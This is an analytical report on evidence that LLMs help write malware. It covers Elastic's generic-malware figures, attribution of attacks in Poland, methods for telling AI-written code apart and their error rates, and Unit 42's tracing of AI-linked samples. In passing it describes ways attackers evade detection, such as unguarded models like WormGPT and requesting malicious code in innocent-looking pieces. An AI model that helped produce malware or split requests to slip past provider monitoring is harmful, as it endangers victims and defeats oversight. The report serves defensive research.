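The investigators disagree about who was behind the attack. CERT Polska attributes all the attacks in its first report to a single actor, whose servers and routers overlap with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. ESET attributes DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence, because of similarities with the group's earlier wipers. Researchers commonly identify Sandworm as a unit of Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities but considered them too general to show that Sandworm took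 part. Both explanations could be partly right, since ESET thinks another group may have prepared the attack for Sandworm.

Either group would be very different from the amateurs with ready-made tools whom Brandsit describes. These attackers prepared for at least weeks, knew how to disable industrial equipment, and wanted to destroy things. If CERT Polska is right that one actor carried out all the attacks, a capable group probably used an LLM for its crudest tool, which it used against the victim that seems to have mattered least to it.

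### What official figures record

Official data support the part of the claim about health care. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which now receives almost 3,000 a day. Reported losses in 2025 exceeded $20 billion. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* puts the report's count for health care at 278 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches. Health care had more ransomware attacks than any other sector of American critical infrastructure, including energy and financial services. These counts cover only the cases that victims reported, so sectors that report a larger share of their attacks will look worse by comparison.

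The situation in Europe is similar. *Raport o zagrozeniach cybernetycznych w sektorze zdrowia 4Q2025* (2026), a Polish report on threats to the health sector, cites an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. More than half of the incidents at European medical institutions in 2025 involved ransomware, and about 28% were break-ins that led to data leaks. The pressure was greatest on the EU's eastern flank, including Poland and the Baltic states. The Polish report links this to the war beyond the EU's border and to hostile campaigns by states, so Polish hospitals have reason to expect more attacks whether or not AI makes malware easier to write.

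Poland's national totals also rose in 2025, but by different amounts in different counts. The Polish government registered 270,000 cyberattacks and 2.5 times as many incidents as in 2024, according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*. ABW, Poland's internal security agency, reports an increase of just over a quarter in the incidents recorded by its response team. The team covers government bodies and critical infrastructure, which Wójcik described as the target of mass campaigns. Most of the team's increase came from security weaknesses it identified and from attempts to deceive people.

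There is less evidence for finance. ESET found a wiper called ZOV at a financial institution in Ukraine in November 2025 and attributes it to Sandworm with high confidence. The attack was part of Russia's war against Ukraine, and ESET does not mention any use of AI.

The FBI's annual report documented criminals' use of AI for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to the American law firm Alston & Bird. The same edition lists 63 new ransomware variants and names Akira, Qilin, RansomHub, LockBit and Medusa among the most frequently reported. But a ransomware attack on a hospital adds one case to the counts of attacks on health care whether AI or a human programmer wrote the malware.

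In its report on 2025, ABW describes criminals using AI mainly to produce convincing bait and graphics for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. AI saves them the time and money they once needed to adapt a campaign to victims in a particular country.

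## Does more generic malware mean more AI-written malware?

It might, but the growth alone can't show it. The rise fits Elastic's explanation, since generic malware should become more common if attackers use LLMs to write new loaders. But Elastic would also count more generic malware if it wrote more generic signatures or if criminals got better at disguising old malware. Elastic's public summaries don't include the data needed to tell these causes apart.

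### Elastic's reasoning

Elastic doesn't spell out its argument, but Kerr's remark about LLMs implies four steps:

1. An LLM lets someone with little programming skill produce a working loader quickly.
2. The code is new, so it doesn't match the signature of any named family.
3. Elastic's product still recognises the file as malicious, and Elastic counts it as generic.
4. Growth in generic malware is therefore a sign that more attackers are using LLMs.

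The last step of the argument is weak. Even if every AI-written loader ended up in the generic category, the growth could have come from other malware in that category.

Still, the rise in generic malware is some evidence that more malware is AI-written. In 2024, before Elastic linked generic threats to AI, its example of one was the work of an aspiring malware developer. Such beginners have the most to gain from an LLM, since established gangs can already write their own loaders. If LLMs had mainly helped gangs improve their existing programs, the growth might have appeared only under those programs' names. Generic malware grew as LLMs improved, when it could have stayed flat or declined.

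The argument lacks an examination of individual files. Kerr doesn't cite one, and neither does Elastic in its press release or executive summary (Elastic, 2025). Elastic repeats on its research page, *Prepare for today's changing threat landscape* (2025), that AI likely drove the rise, but adds no evidence. Kerr's quotation in the press release is about attackers' speed and doesn't mention AI. In the post, Kerr also names malware that Elastic profiled in detail, including the infostealers BANSHEE and EDDIESTEALER, but doesn't link any of it to an LLM.

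Elastic's researchers may know more than they have said in public. Writing a signature for a file requires studying it first, and a team that does this daily might notice if new loaders began to look like a chatbot's work. Outsiders can't give that impression much weight without knowing how many files the team examined and how it chose them. A fairly easy check would be to draw a few hundred generic files at random from each year's data and have analysts look for signs of AI authorship without knowing which year each file came from.

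### How a file gets the generic label

Elastic's labels come from the names of its signatures, such as `Linux.Proxy.Frp`, which gives the operating system, the category and the family. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, lists matches for an Elastic signature called `Windows_Generic_Threat_f57e5e2a`. In this name, "Generic" replaces the category, "Threat" replaces the family, and the last part is an identifier. You can't tell from the name whether a matching file is a loader, an infostealer or something else.

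"Generic" can also appear in a signature's name where the malware family would go. Elastic's *Global Threat Report* (2022) counted one such signature, `Linux.Backdoor.Generic`, as a backdoor. The 2024 edition gives 8.03% for the generic category but 5.01% for a family called "Generic", probably because the two figures cover different signatures.

Elastic's argument also has a problem because signatures describe patterns already found in malware. If an LLM writes a loader that contains no such pattern, the file matches no signature, generic or specific. In 2024 Elastic counted only signature matches in its malware statistics, so this loader would have been missing from them even if a behaviour rule had stopped it. It would enter the generic count only if it shared code with malware Elastic had already seen, or once an analyst had written a signature for it.

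The generic count therefore captures recurring code better than new code. By late July 2026, MalwareBazaar had recorded 305 matches for the signature ending in f57e5e2a. Files that share a pattern often have a common origin, such as a kit or a developer who keeps revising one loader. That developer may well have used an LLM. But if hundreds of people each asked a chatbot for a new loader, the results would be less likely to share a pattern, unless the model kept producing the same stretch of code.

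Elastic may have changed its method in 2025. Security products can also use machine-learning models to judge a file malicious without a signature, and if Elastic included such detections, its figures would cover genuinely new loaders. But the 2024 and 2025 figures would then measure different things, so the difference between them wouldn't reliably measure growth.

### Other reasons for the growth

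Elastic would find more generic malware if it wrote more generic signatures, and it seems to have added some during the months that the 2025 edition covers. Three signatures in the `Windows_Generic_Threat` series first matched a file on MalwareBazaar in those months (July 2024, January 2025 and May 2025), though Elastic could have written them earlier.

In March 2025, MalwareBazaar recorded its first match for another kind of generic signature, `Windows_Generic_MalCert`. Judging by its name, it seems to detect certificates that criminals use to make malware appear to come from a legitimate publisher. If so, it could match any program with such a certificate, including a well-known infostealer.

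Elastic's full set of signatures has also grown. YARAify's *YARA Rule Repository*, from the same operator as MalwareBazaar, lists 3,144, compared with 2,075 in what appears to be an older copy of the page. Neither copy is dated, so it is unclear how many signatures Elastic added between June 2024 and July 2025, or how many of those were generic.

The count also depends on how broad each signature is. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, advises signature writers to target a specific family, because a signature for a whole category "catches everything and nothing". Loosening a single condition in a broad signature can add many files to the count. Elastic could test for this by scanning stored malware from the 2024 data with the 2025 signatures. If the generic share were far above 8%, much of the generic malware was already there in 2024, whereas a share near 8% would mean the files had probably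 changed.

Attackers may also have hidden known malware better. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a small piece of code that restores the program in memory. Elastic wrote in 2022 that it commonly saw trojans packed to get past signatures. A packed copy of Lumma on disk no longer contains the patterns in Lumma's signature, but its wrapper may match a generic signature. Lumma's own signature can still match in memory if the security product lets the file run, but if the product blocks the file on disk, the detection stays generic. Elastic could have turned named detections into generic ones just by blocking more files before they ran.

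Analysts could check by unpacking the generic files and identifying their contents. Outsiders could make a rough start with public samples, because MalwareBazaar lists the files that match each signature and any family names contributors have given them. Finding Lumma inside a file would show that the main program was old, but an LLM might still have written the wrapper, which is much like the simple loaders Elastic has in mind.

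Unskilled attackers can also buy or rent malware kits from other criminals instead of writing code themselves or with AI. Many of these kits produce a fresh file for each buyer. In Elastic's *Global Threat Report* (2023), off-the-shelf tools made up about 68% of malware infections on Windows. In the same report, Elastic explained how rented ransomware serves people who can't program their own. Off-the-shelf tools remained popular in 2025, when named infostealer families made up more than 24% of Kerr's Windows samples. Elastic may count a new kit as generic until it has a signature for it, and then counts it under the kit's own name.

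Files from one kit usually share most of their code and differ in details such as the address of the attacker's server. If Elastic grouped its generic files by shared code and most fell into a few large groups, a few kits or developers would explain the growth in generic malware better than many beginners using chatbots. A kit's developer could also have used an LLM, but then the growth would reflect the kit's sales as well as the model's abilities.

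Leaked and published source code is the hardest of these causes to separate from AI. Mirai's creator released the code for the malware, which takes over routers and cameras, in 2016, and others have been making variants since. Elastic's 2023 edition describes an espionage group that built its malware SOMNIRECORD from an open-source project called DNS-Persist. If someone changes such code enough, the old signature stops matching and the file may be labeled generic.

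Analysts can compare generic files with known source code to find this kind of reuse, but a match wouldn't rule out AI. Help Net Security writes that attackers use LLMs to "build or tweak" their tools, and a model can rewrite a leaked loader as easily as write a new one. Analysts would also need evidence of whether a person or a model made the changes.

The customers who share data also change from year to year. More Macs among Elastic's customers could have contributed to the rise in the generic share but can't have been the main cause. "Generic" was the most common malware name on Macs in the 2023 edition and only the seventh most common on Windows, but Macs produced only 1.68% of malware detections in the 2024 edition. That percentage would have had to grow about tenfold to add 15.5 points to the generic share. New customers with badly protected Windows machines could have had a larger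 effect. Elastic could rule out both possibilities by comparing only customers who shared data in both years.

Finally, the generic share may have risen because other malware declined. Cobalt Strike, Metasploit, Sliver, Donutloader and Meterpreter, which are mostly tools made for security testers, accounted for 65.7% of signature matches in the 2024 edition. If all five had disappeared and nothing else had changed, the generic share would have risen from 8.03% to 23.4%. If Elastic's 15.5% increase means percentage points, the actual share in 2025 was almost the same, at 23.5%.

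Elastic still found some Cobalt Strike in 2025, so testers' tools hadn't all disappeared. Other malware also took their place. GhostPulse, Remcos, Lumma and Redline made up more than a third of the 2025 signature matches, according to Elastic, though none of them was among the ten most common families a year earlier. So a decline in testers' tools probably explains only part of the rise. The number of generic detections per thousand machines in each year would show how much generic malware had increased.

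Monthly figures would help tell several of these causes apart. Detections should jump soon after Elastic distributes a new signature. Detections of a kit should rise when it goes on sale and may fall when the police seize its servers. Growing use of LLMs would probably produce a more gradual increase across many unrelated files. Elastic already charted some malware over time in its 2022 and 2023 editions.

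### What Elastic said in earlier years

Elastic had blamed AI before it reported any growth in generic malware. In the press release for the report's 2023 edition, Jake King, then Elastic's head of security intelligence, said that open-source software, commodity malware and AI had "lowered the barrier to entry for attackers" (Elastic, 2023). The other two causes he named are also among the rival explanations for the 2025 figures.

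A year later, Elastic was more sceptical. It said generative AI hadn't increased the amount or impact of attacks, and it predicted that AI would lead to more social engineering but made no such prediction about malware. By 2025, it considered LLMs a likely cause of the growth in generic malware.

Elastic doesn't explain in its public summaries why it changed its view. LLMs had improved, and the company now had a larger rise to explain. But its 2024 statement has the same weakness as the 2025 one. Elastic's alerts don't show who wrote a file, so the company couldn't have established that AI wasn't adding to the minor rise in threats it noted that year. A safer reading is that its researchers had seen no clear sign of AI's influence. The two editions together don't show that AI-written malware went from rare to common in a year.

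Elastic's older data don't help much in judging whether 8.03% was a normal level. The 2022 and 2023 editions have no generic category, and the categories listed in the 2023 edition add up to 99.9% without one. Elastic therefore has at most two comparable values, too few to show whether a swing of 15.5 points is unusual for this category.

Other categories have had such swings too. Trojans fell from 80.5% of malware in the 2022 edition to 61.0% in 2023, and most of that share went to cryptominers and proxies (programs that relay an attacker's traffic). Trojans fell by a similar amount in 2025, but this time generic malware seems to have gained most of the share they lost.

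The name "Generic" was already common before the category existed. In the 2022 edition, whose charts end before OpenAI released ChatGPT, it accounted for 5.92% of Linux detections, or about 3.2% of detections on all systems. A year later it was the third most common malware name overall. Its share was at most 12.5%, because it ranked below Frp, a proxy, and all proxies together made up 12.5%. So Elastic was finding plenty of malware it couldn't name before LLMs could have written much of it. Still, a generic share of 23.5% in 2025 would be well above these levels, which suggests that something changed.

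### How plausible is AI as a cause?

Elastic's explanation fits AI developments at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about a third of the problems in August 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved more than 70% in May 2025. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download and run without a provider monitoring their requests.

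A simple loader is much less demanding than these tests and can take only a few dozen lines of code. Earlier models could already write such code, so progress in AI doesn't by itself explain why growth would appear in the 2025 edition but not the previous one. The delay makes more sense if attackers needed time to adopt the models, or if models without effective safeguards became easier to get.

Other security companies also found AI-written malware around this time. In several malware collections, Arctic Wolf counted more than 22,000 distinct files that matched its signatures for AI-related code between February 2025 and February 2026. That total includes AI-calling malware, and only the first six months or so of that period overlap with Elastic's data. ESET's *Rapport général sur les menaces S2 2025* (2025) announced that malware generated wholly or partly by AI had arrived, but it covers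 the second half of 2025, mostly after Elastic's data end.

LLMs therefore probably wrote some of the generic malware that Elastic found, but nobody outside the company can say whether they account for most of the 15.5% or very little of it. Arctic Wolf could fairly easily test one part of Elastic's argument by running Elastic's public signatures on the AI-written files among its own 22,000 and counting how many match a generic signature, a named family or nothing.

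## How can analysts tell that AI wrote a piece of malware?

Analysts usually can't tell from the finished file alone. A readable script may have comments or names typical of an LLM, but compiling removes most of these, attackers edit what a model gives them, and innocent software now has the same traits. The best evidence is the developer's own plans and chats or the records of the company that runs the model, but analysts rarely see either.

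### Style in readable scripts

Coding style is the weakest evidence and the easiest to get. Unless the attacker has scrambled a script, an analyst can check it for LLM habits that are rare among malware authors.

Lindsay Kaye, vice-president of threat intelligence at the anti-fraud company HUMAN Security, describes several signs of AI authorship in a November 2026 interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). Some malicious scripts have a comment describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Kaye says this is good practice in ordinary software but not something a malware author would do. She also notices log messages, the notes a program writes about its own progress, that share one structure and have the spelling and grammar of a professional product.

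To her knowledge, though, Kaye hasn't taken apart any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. She sees AI's effect most clearly in the number of apps used in advertising-fraud campaigns, which has grown from tens to hundreds. The apps also look mass-produced.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel looks for similar signs. In *AI malware* (Scholes, 2026), he describes unpacking malware and finding a script full of emojis or Russian comments. Such scripts go back at least to April 2024. *Agentic AI Malware* (Wüest, 2025) lists three early cases: a script with English comments that loaded the infostealer Rhadamanthys, a script with French comments throughout that delivered common malware, and a tool from the ransomware group FunkSec for flooding websites with traffic. *Deepfake deception*, from Wüest's employer, the email-security company xorlab, suggests that inexperienced attackers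 forgot to clean up the comments in scripts like these.

Comments in a script may be a sign of carelessness as well as of AI. An attacker can delete them or ask the model to leave them out, so their absence is little evidence that a person wrote the script. A person could also add emojis to mislead investigators. In The CyberWire's *Only Malware in the Building 3.10.26* (2026), Selena Larson mentions AI-written malware from developers who clearly didn't know what they were doing, and also from fairly good ones who were working faster. The good ones are probably more likely to remove these signs, so the malware that analysts identify as AI-written would be skewed toward less skilled developers.

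Placeholder names are an even weaker sign. Kaye still finds names such as `MyWindowClass`, which suggest that the author took example code from the internet. Malware authors were copying such code long before they could get it from an LLM.

A change in style within one file is better evidence of AI, and CERT Polska noticed one in LazyWiper, the script from the Polish attacks. One programmer's habits should stay much the same throughout a short script. The change could also come from code copied from another person, but copying doesn't explain LazyWiper's nonsensical comments as easily.

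Marcus Hutchins, also at Expel, makes the bolder claim that a state-backed hacking group's code revealed the exact model it had used. Scholes doesn't say how Hutchins checked this. The idea is plausible, because in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) had 20 LLMs write 50,000 programs and trained a classifier that identified the right model 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. But every program in that test came from one of the 20 models, and the classifier would have attributed even a human programmer's file to one of them.

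### What compiling removes

An analyst looking at a compiled program doesn't see the code as its developer wrote it. Suppose an LLM writes a function called `collect_browser_passwords`, with a comment that begins "Step 1: find the profile folder". The compiler discards the comment and the spacing. The program can run without the function's name, so that usually disappears too. The compiler may also reorder instructions or merge small functions to make the program faster.

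Analysts use a decompiler to turn the instructions back into readable code, but it gives functions placeholder names such as `sub_401000` and only approximates the original structure. Kaye says that analysts lose a lot of context this way, and that deliberate scrambling makes the code even harder to analyze. When an attacker uses a custom scrambling technique, she finds it hard to tell whether AI helped to create it.

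Some clues survive compilation because the compiler has to keep any text that the program uses while it runs. This text can include uniform log messages and any emojis in them. Python programs packaged for Windows also tend to keep more of the original names from their source code than C programs do.

Some signs of AI authorship may also survive changes to the code. When Tihanyi and colleagues stripped comments and formatting from their JavaScript programs, their method still identified the model in 91% of cases, and it was right in 93% after a tool had shortened the names. They think the method relies on a program's structure and on how data moves through it. They also cite earlier research that identified programmers from compiled code more often than chance would. Beating chance is useful in research, but an analyst would need much stronger evidence to make a claim about one file.

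Malware is almost as easy to detect without its original comments and names. In *MASCOT-Android*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate 606 malicious Android projects from 606 harmless ones. It was right 89.8% of the time with the full source code, and 90.6% of the time after they had removed the comments, neutralised the names and kept the lists of outside code that each file uses, to imitate decompiled code. A security product can therefore recognise a compiled file as malicious even when almost no trace of its author's style remains. McBroom says of malware in use that AI changes how attackers write the code but not how it runs.

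### Edited code and innocent code

*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a 2025 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports that attackers seem to refine AI-written malware by hand. It suggests that made-up details, unstable code and a lack of testing may be keeping attackers from automating the process further.

Hutchins tried to make malware with AI, first posing as a novice and then working as an expert. The novice tended to get malware that didn't work. Hutchins also found that moderately skilled attackers would get working code that used the most common methods, which antivirus products detect best. A capable attacker would replace those parts and might then pack or scramble the result. "AI-written" is then a matter of degree, because the model may have contributed one function, or a draft that somebody rewrote line by line.

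Neat comments and emojis are no reason to suspect a file of being malware, because ordinary programmers now use the same models as malware writers. In TechRadar's *Ghosts in the machine*, an opinion piece from August 2026, Ken Ammon cites Anthropic's figure that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own production software.

They can also mislead an analyst who already knows that a file is malicious. The attacker with the fake video editor could take a real open-source editor that an LLM had helped to write and add a ten-year-old loader to it. The LLM-style comments in the editor would really come from an LLM, but humans would have written all of the malicious code.

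### Classifiers

A classifier judges style automatically. Researchers train it on code written by people and by LLMs, and it learns which features separate the two. They usually score it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines recall (the share of AI-written files that it flags) with precision (the share of flagged files that are AI-written). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

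Classifiers do very well on code that resembles their training examples. *Detection of LLM-Generated Java Code Using Discretized Nested Bigrams* (2025) reports an accuracy of more than 96% on 976 Java files, though the only models involved were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *SIEVE* (2026), a paper about a tool for collecting code from GitHub, describes a classifier trained on 114,186 snippets in four programming languages. Nine LLMs wrote half of the snippets. The classifier had 97% recall and 93% precision on snippets held back for testing.

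Those snippets came from the same models and the same kind of prompts as the training data, so *SIEVE* doesn't treat the result as evidence about unfamiliar LLMs. Some labels may also be wrong, because the "human-written" snippets come from GitHub projects started after January 2024, when many programmers were already using LLMs.

Two larger efforts tested detectors on unfamiliar code. In SemEval-2026 Task 13, a research competition, teams trained their classifiers on up to 500,000 snippets of contest-style code in Python, Java and C++. The test added other languages and kinds of software. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026) describes one of the best entries, built on LLMs of several sizes. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples written by people and 77 models and ran a range of existing detection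 methods on them.

| Classifier | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| *SIEVE* (F1) | 0.948 | – |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, largest model (macro-F1) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| Berdichevsky and colleagues, smallest model (macro-F1) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Orel and colleagues, average, new languages (macro-F1) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Orel and colleagues, average, new kinds of software (macro-F1) | 0.63 | 0.20 |

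A model's near-perfect score on familiar code does little to predict how well it will do on unfamiliar code. Berdichevsky and colleagues' largest and smallest models scored almost the same on familiar code, but only the largest did well on the rest.

The purpose of the code mattered more than its language. Orel and colleagues found that the detectors relied heavily on features of contest code, such as a class named `Solution`, and mistook unusual human code for AI code. Six of the simpler detectors scored 0.18, far below the 0.46 expected from random guessing. That 0.46 implies that about 78% of the test files belonged to one class, probably human-written code. If so, a detector that labelled every file as AI-written would also score 0.18.

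New models also make detection harder. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) trained detectors on the output of every LLM in its collection except one, then tested them on code from the omitted model. The best F1 score was 0.924, on code from GPT-4o, and the detectors did worst on code from Llama and o3-mini. Attackers can switch to a new model on the day of its release, before anyone has trained a classifier on its output.

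Classifiers also perform poorly on code that a person and a model wrote together, such as AI output that an attacker has edited. Orel and colleagues had their classifiers sort code into four categories: human-written, AI-written, hybrid, and AI-written but designed to look human. The best one labelled only 39% of the hybrid files correctly and labelled 58% of them as purely AI-written. It also put 23% of the human-written files in one of the three categories that involve AI. The system in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), which ranked fifth of 32 in the competition's version of this task, also scored lowest on hybrid code.

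AI-written malware is probably harder to identify than the code in these tests. To keep their data clean, Orel and colleagues left out code that software couldn't parse, code that was very simple or very complex, and files with text in languages other than English. The first two filters would often exclude scrambled malware, and the third would exclude the scripts with French and Russian comments.

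Li and colleagues gathered the source code of 1,093 Android malware projects from GitHub, dating from January 2011 to January 2025. They checked the Java projects with GPTZero, an AI detector made mainly for prose, and GPTSniffer, one made for code. Both have known weaknesses. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that seven detectors made for prose did poorly on code, and *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (2024) reports that GPTSniffer failed to generalize to new languages, tasks and LLMs.

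The number of flagged projects began to rise in 2017 and 2018, and flagged projects clustered more densely after 2022. Li and colleagues see a rough match with the history of language models, including the release of GPT-1 in 2018, but they accept that the flags on some projects from before 2018 are wrong. Flags on projects from the next year or two must also be wrong, because GPT-1 couldn't write a working Android app and GitHub's Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, came out in 2021. These early flags show how often the tools err on human-written malware. Some of the later rise may still come from AI-written malware, since a steady error rate wouldn't produce it.

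The two tools disagreed sharply about one file, from a 2024 version of an app that reveals a phone's location by text message. GPTSniffer put the probability that an LLM wrote it at 99.9%, while GPTZero classified it as mainly human-written but marked 13 passages as possible traces of AI. GPTZero's reasons included a lack of "creative grammar" in some lines that write to a log, though there is little reason to expect that in computer code. Li and colleagues advise against concluding from such results that an LLM helped with any particular piece of malware.

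### An illustrative example with a million files

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when AI-written files are rare. In a hypothetical example, a security company has 1,000,000 malicious files, and AI wrote 20,000 (2%) of them. If the company's classifier catches 95% of the AI-written files and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 19,000 files that AI wrote and 49,000 that it didn't.

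The classifier correctly flags 19,000 of the 20,000 AI-written files (95%), but it also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 human-written ones (5%). Only 28% of the 68,000 flagged files are AI-written, so a flagged file picked at random was probably written by a person.

The published classifiers could be less reliable where few files are AI-written. The scores in *SIEVE* imply that its classifier wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the human-written snippets. Even so, 93% of the snippets it flagged were AI-written, because just over half of the test snippets were. If only 2% of files were AI-written and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of the flagged files would be AI-written.

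The company could still estimate how many files AI wrote if it knew the classifier's error rates exactly. The classifier would flag 50,000 files if AI had written none of them, and each AI-written file adds an average of 0.9 flags. Dividing the 18,000 extra flags by 0.9 gives an estimate of 20,000 AI-written files.

But the estimate is only accurate if the false-alarm rate stays the same. If a new style of human-written malware raised that rate from 5% to 7%, the classifier would flag 87,600 files. The company, still assuming 5%, would conclude that AI had written about 42,000 files and announce that AI-written malware had doubled in a year, even though the true number hadn't changed.

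### Prompts and access keys in the file

Prompts and access keys in a file are firmer evidence than its style, but they mostly show that the file can call a model. They don't show who wrote it, since a person can easily write a program that sends prompts to an LLM.

A key is the secret code that identifies a customer to an AI company's servers. Keys are easy to search for because they follow fixed patterns. Every OpenAI key, for example, contains the company's name in encoded form. SentinelLABS wrote YARA signatures for such patterns and ran them on a year of files from VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It found more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys, and almost all the files were harmless. Many developers had probably left a key in their app by mistake. The malicious files had started out as harmless applications.

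Searching for prompts worked better. SentinelLABS extracted them from files and had an LLM rate how malicious each one looked, so that analysts could read the worst first. A prompt can show what the developer wanted done, but not always why. PromptLock, for example, contained prompts for searching a victim's files, and ESET announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project.

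These remnants can also help to date malware. SentinelLABS found a program it named MalTerminal, which uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or a remote-control tool. The program contacts OpenAI at an address the company retired in early November 2023, so the code was probably written before then. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

A key found in malware is a poor guide to the attacker's identity because it may have been stolen. LameHug, the malware linked to FANCY BEAR, contained 284 keys for the AI platform Hugging Face, and they came from a collection of stolen login details that had been circulating since 2023.

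Leftover chatbot text could sometimes point to AI authorship. If a developer pasted a chatbot's whole reply into a script, the sentence introducing the code would be hard to explain any other way. But the developer could easily delete that sentence, as with explanatory comments, and compiling would remove it unless the program used the text.

### Planning files and chat logs

The developer's working files are much stronger evidence. They may include a project plan for an AI coding tool, or a chat in which the developer asks for a function, then reports an error and asks for a correction. These files can show which parts the model wrote, in what order, and how much the developer changed.

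A chat may show that a model produced some code, but analysts still need to check that the code ended up in the malware, because the developer may have thrown it away. If the malware is a script, they can compare it with the code from the chat line by line. If it is a compiled program, they can look for the same messages in both, or compile the code from the chat and compare the results. Plans need more caution than chats, because LLMs readily write long plans for features that nobody ever builds. A developer who sells malware might also exaggerate AI's part in it to impress customers.

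Analysts get files such as plans and chat logs only when someone makes a mistake, such as leaving a folder open on a server, or when the police seize a computer. Check Point, an Israeli security company, had planning files for VoidLink. IBM's *The newest AI malware vs. 40 years of hacker culture* describes VoidLink as perhaps the first thoroughly documented malware framework made with significant AI help. Kaye, who hadn't yet come across fully AI-written malware, gave VoidLink as an example of it. Cisco Talos, another research team, has studied chat logs.

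### Account records at the AI company

The company that runs a model can have the best evidence, because its records may contain an account's prompts, replies, timestamps and payment details. If code in a reply matches code in a malware sample and the reply is older than the sample, the code almost certainly came from the model. The company can also see failed attempts, which never appear in malware collections.

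These records are better evidence about the code than about the person who requested it. The account may be stolen or in a false name, and if the attacker used leaked keys like LameHug's, the records lead to the key's owner instead. A match is also harder to find if the attacker requested the program in small, innocent-looking pieces and assembled them elsewhere. Without a match, the company knows only that somebody asked for malicious code, and that person could be a student or a security tester.

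Outside researchers depend on what AI companies choose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described banning users for developing malware, but outsiders can't search the companies' records for a file they have found. Companies also have their reputations to consider when they decide which cases to make public. No company has such records when attackers run a model, such as DeepSeek's R1, on their own computers.

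## How common is AI-made malware in real attacks?

Nobody knows what share of the malware in real attacks is AI-made. Security companies have counted files with visible traces of AI, attacks by groups that use AI, and new malware of every kind. Their counts show that some AI-written malware has reached victims and that AI hasn't caused a surge in total malware. AI could still have written a small or large part of that total.

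### How Unit 42 traced 405 samples

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, has made the most direct attempt at a count. In its study, published on 25 August 2026, McBroom took malware that already had some link to AI and checked how much of it had turned up on customers' computers.

Unit 42 gathered 405 samples from published research, VirusTotal and reports from WildFire, Palo Alto's service for running suspicious files on an isolated system. It accepted almost any link to AI, whether AI was a working part of the malware, part of how it reached victims, or just part of its branding. The set therefore ranges from ransomware that relies on an LLM to cryptominers whose only link to AI was "ChatGPT" in the file name.

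The team then searched for the hashes of the 405 files in records from Palo Alto's products. Twelve of the files, or 3%, had appeared on computers running Cortex XDR, the company's security software for laptops and servers. The search excluded customers' test accounts. Cortex and the company's firewalls had forwarded about 15 to 20 of the 405 files to WildFire, probably including the 12.

According to McBroom, the other 97% were mostly code published to demonstrate a technique. Many of these files could attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and a research group or university had uploaded them once. Some were ransomware that demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Other files came from companies testing their own defences, which had uploaded the same file several times in a short period, often during office hours. The rest were AI-branded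 malware.

These signs are reasonable but not conclusive. Inexperienced attackers also leave detailed debugging messages in their code, which McBroom counts as a mark of research code, reasoning that a working attacker would remove them. Arctic Wolf describes a program called deepseek_rootkit that spreads from server to server, mines cryptocurrency and keeps a log named after the AI model that probably wrote the program. Unit 42 may have mistaken some malware of this kind for research.

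### What the missing 97% can't show

The search covered only one company's customers, so it can't establish McBroom's conclusion that about 97% of the samples "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal". McBroom also calls the AI-branded files real threats to the people who download them. Many of those people probably use home computers without Cortex, so the search would have missed them.

A hash search also misses any copy that an attacker has altered slightly for a particular victim. This matters more for AI-written malware if, as many researchers expect, AI makes new versions easier to produce.

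A more serious limitation is that both sets of records end in June 2025, 14 months before the study came out. The Cortex records begin in December 2024 and the WildFire records in June 2024. McBroom doesn't say when Unit 42 gathered the samples. If it was still gathering them in 2026, any files made after June 2025 couldn't have appeared in the records.

The set probably includes some later files, because the ransomware with the unusable Bitcoin address resembles PromptLock, the university project. xorlab's *From Vibe Hacking to Agentic Threats* reports that ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal in August 2025. If half of the 405 samples were that recent, the 12 matches would come from about 200 files, a rate of 6%. That is still low, but it would describe only the first half of 2025.

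The study also doesn't include a comparison with ordinary malware, most of which may never reach a Cortex customer either. *Malware*, a statistics page from AV-TEST, a German institute that tests security products, notes that many samples are active only briefly. Unit 42 could have searched the same records for 405 randomly chosen samples with no link to AI. If 3% of those had appeared too, the low rate would have nothing to do with AI.

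SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* summarises the study mostly accurately, but its headline implies a comparison that Unit 42 didn't make.

### The 12 files on customers' machines

The 12 files belong to five malware families, and the evidence of AI use varies a lot between them. Most are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams think an LLM helped to write. McBroom's text mentions seven versions, but the file list at the end has eight, which fits the total of 12.

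McBroom also sees a sign of AI in how quickly the developer worked, compiling seven versions between 1 and 6 January 2025. This is weak evidence, since programmers often compile a program several times a day. CrowdStrike offers better evidence in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). It traces encryption flaws shared by FunkLocker, the FunkSec group's ransomware, and another program called RALord to templates generated by WormGPT, an AI model without the usual safeguards.

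The other four files have looser links to AI:

- Recipe Lister poses as an app for finding recipes and installs a backdoor. McBroom calls it an AI application but doesn't explain what the AI does.
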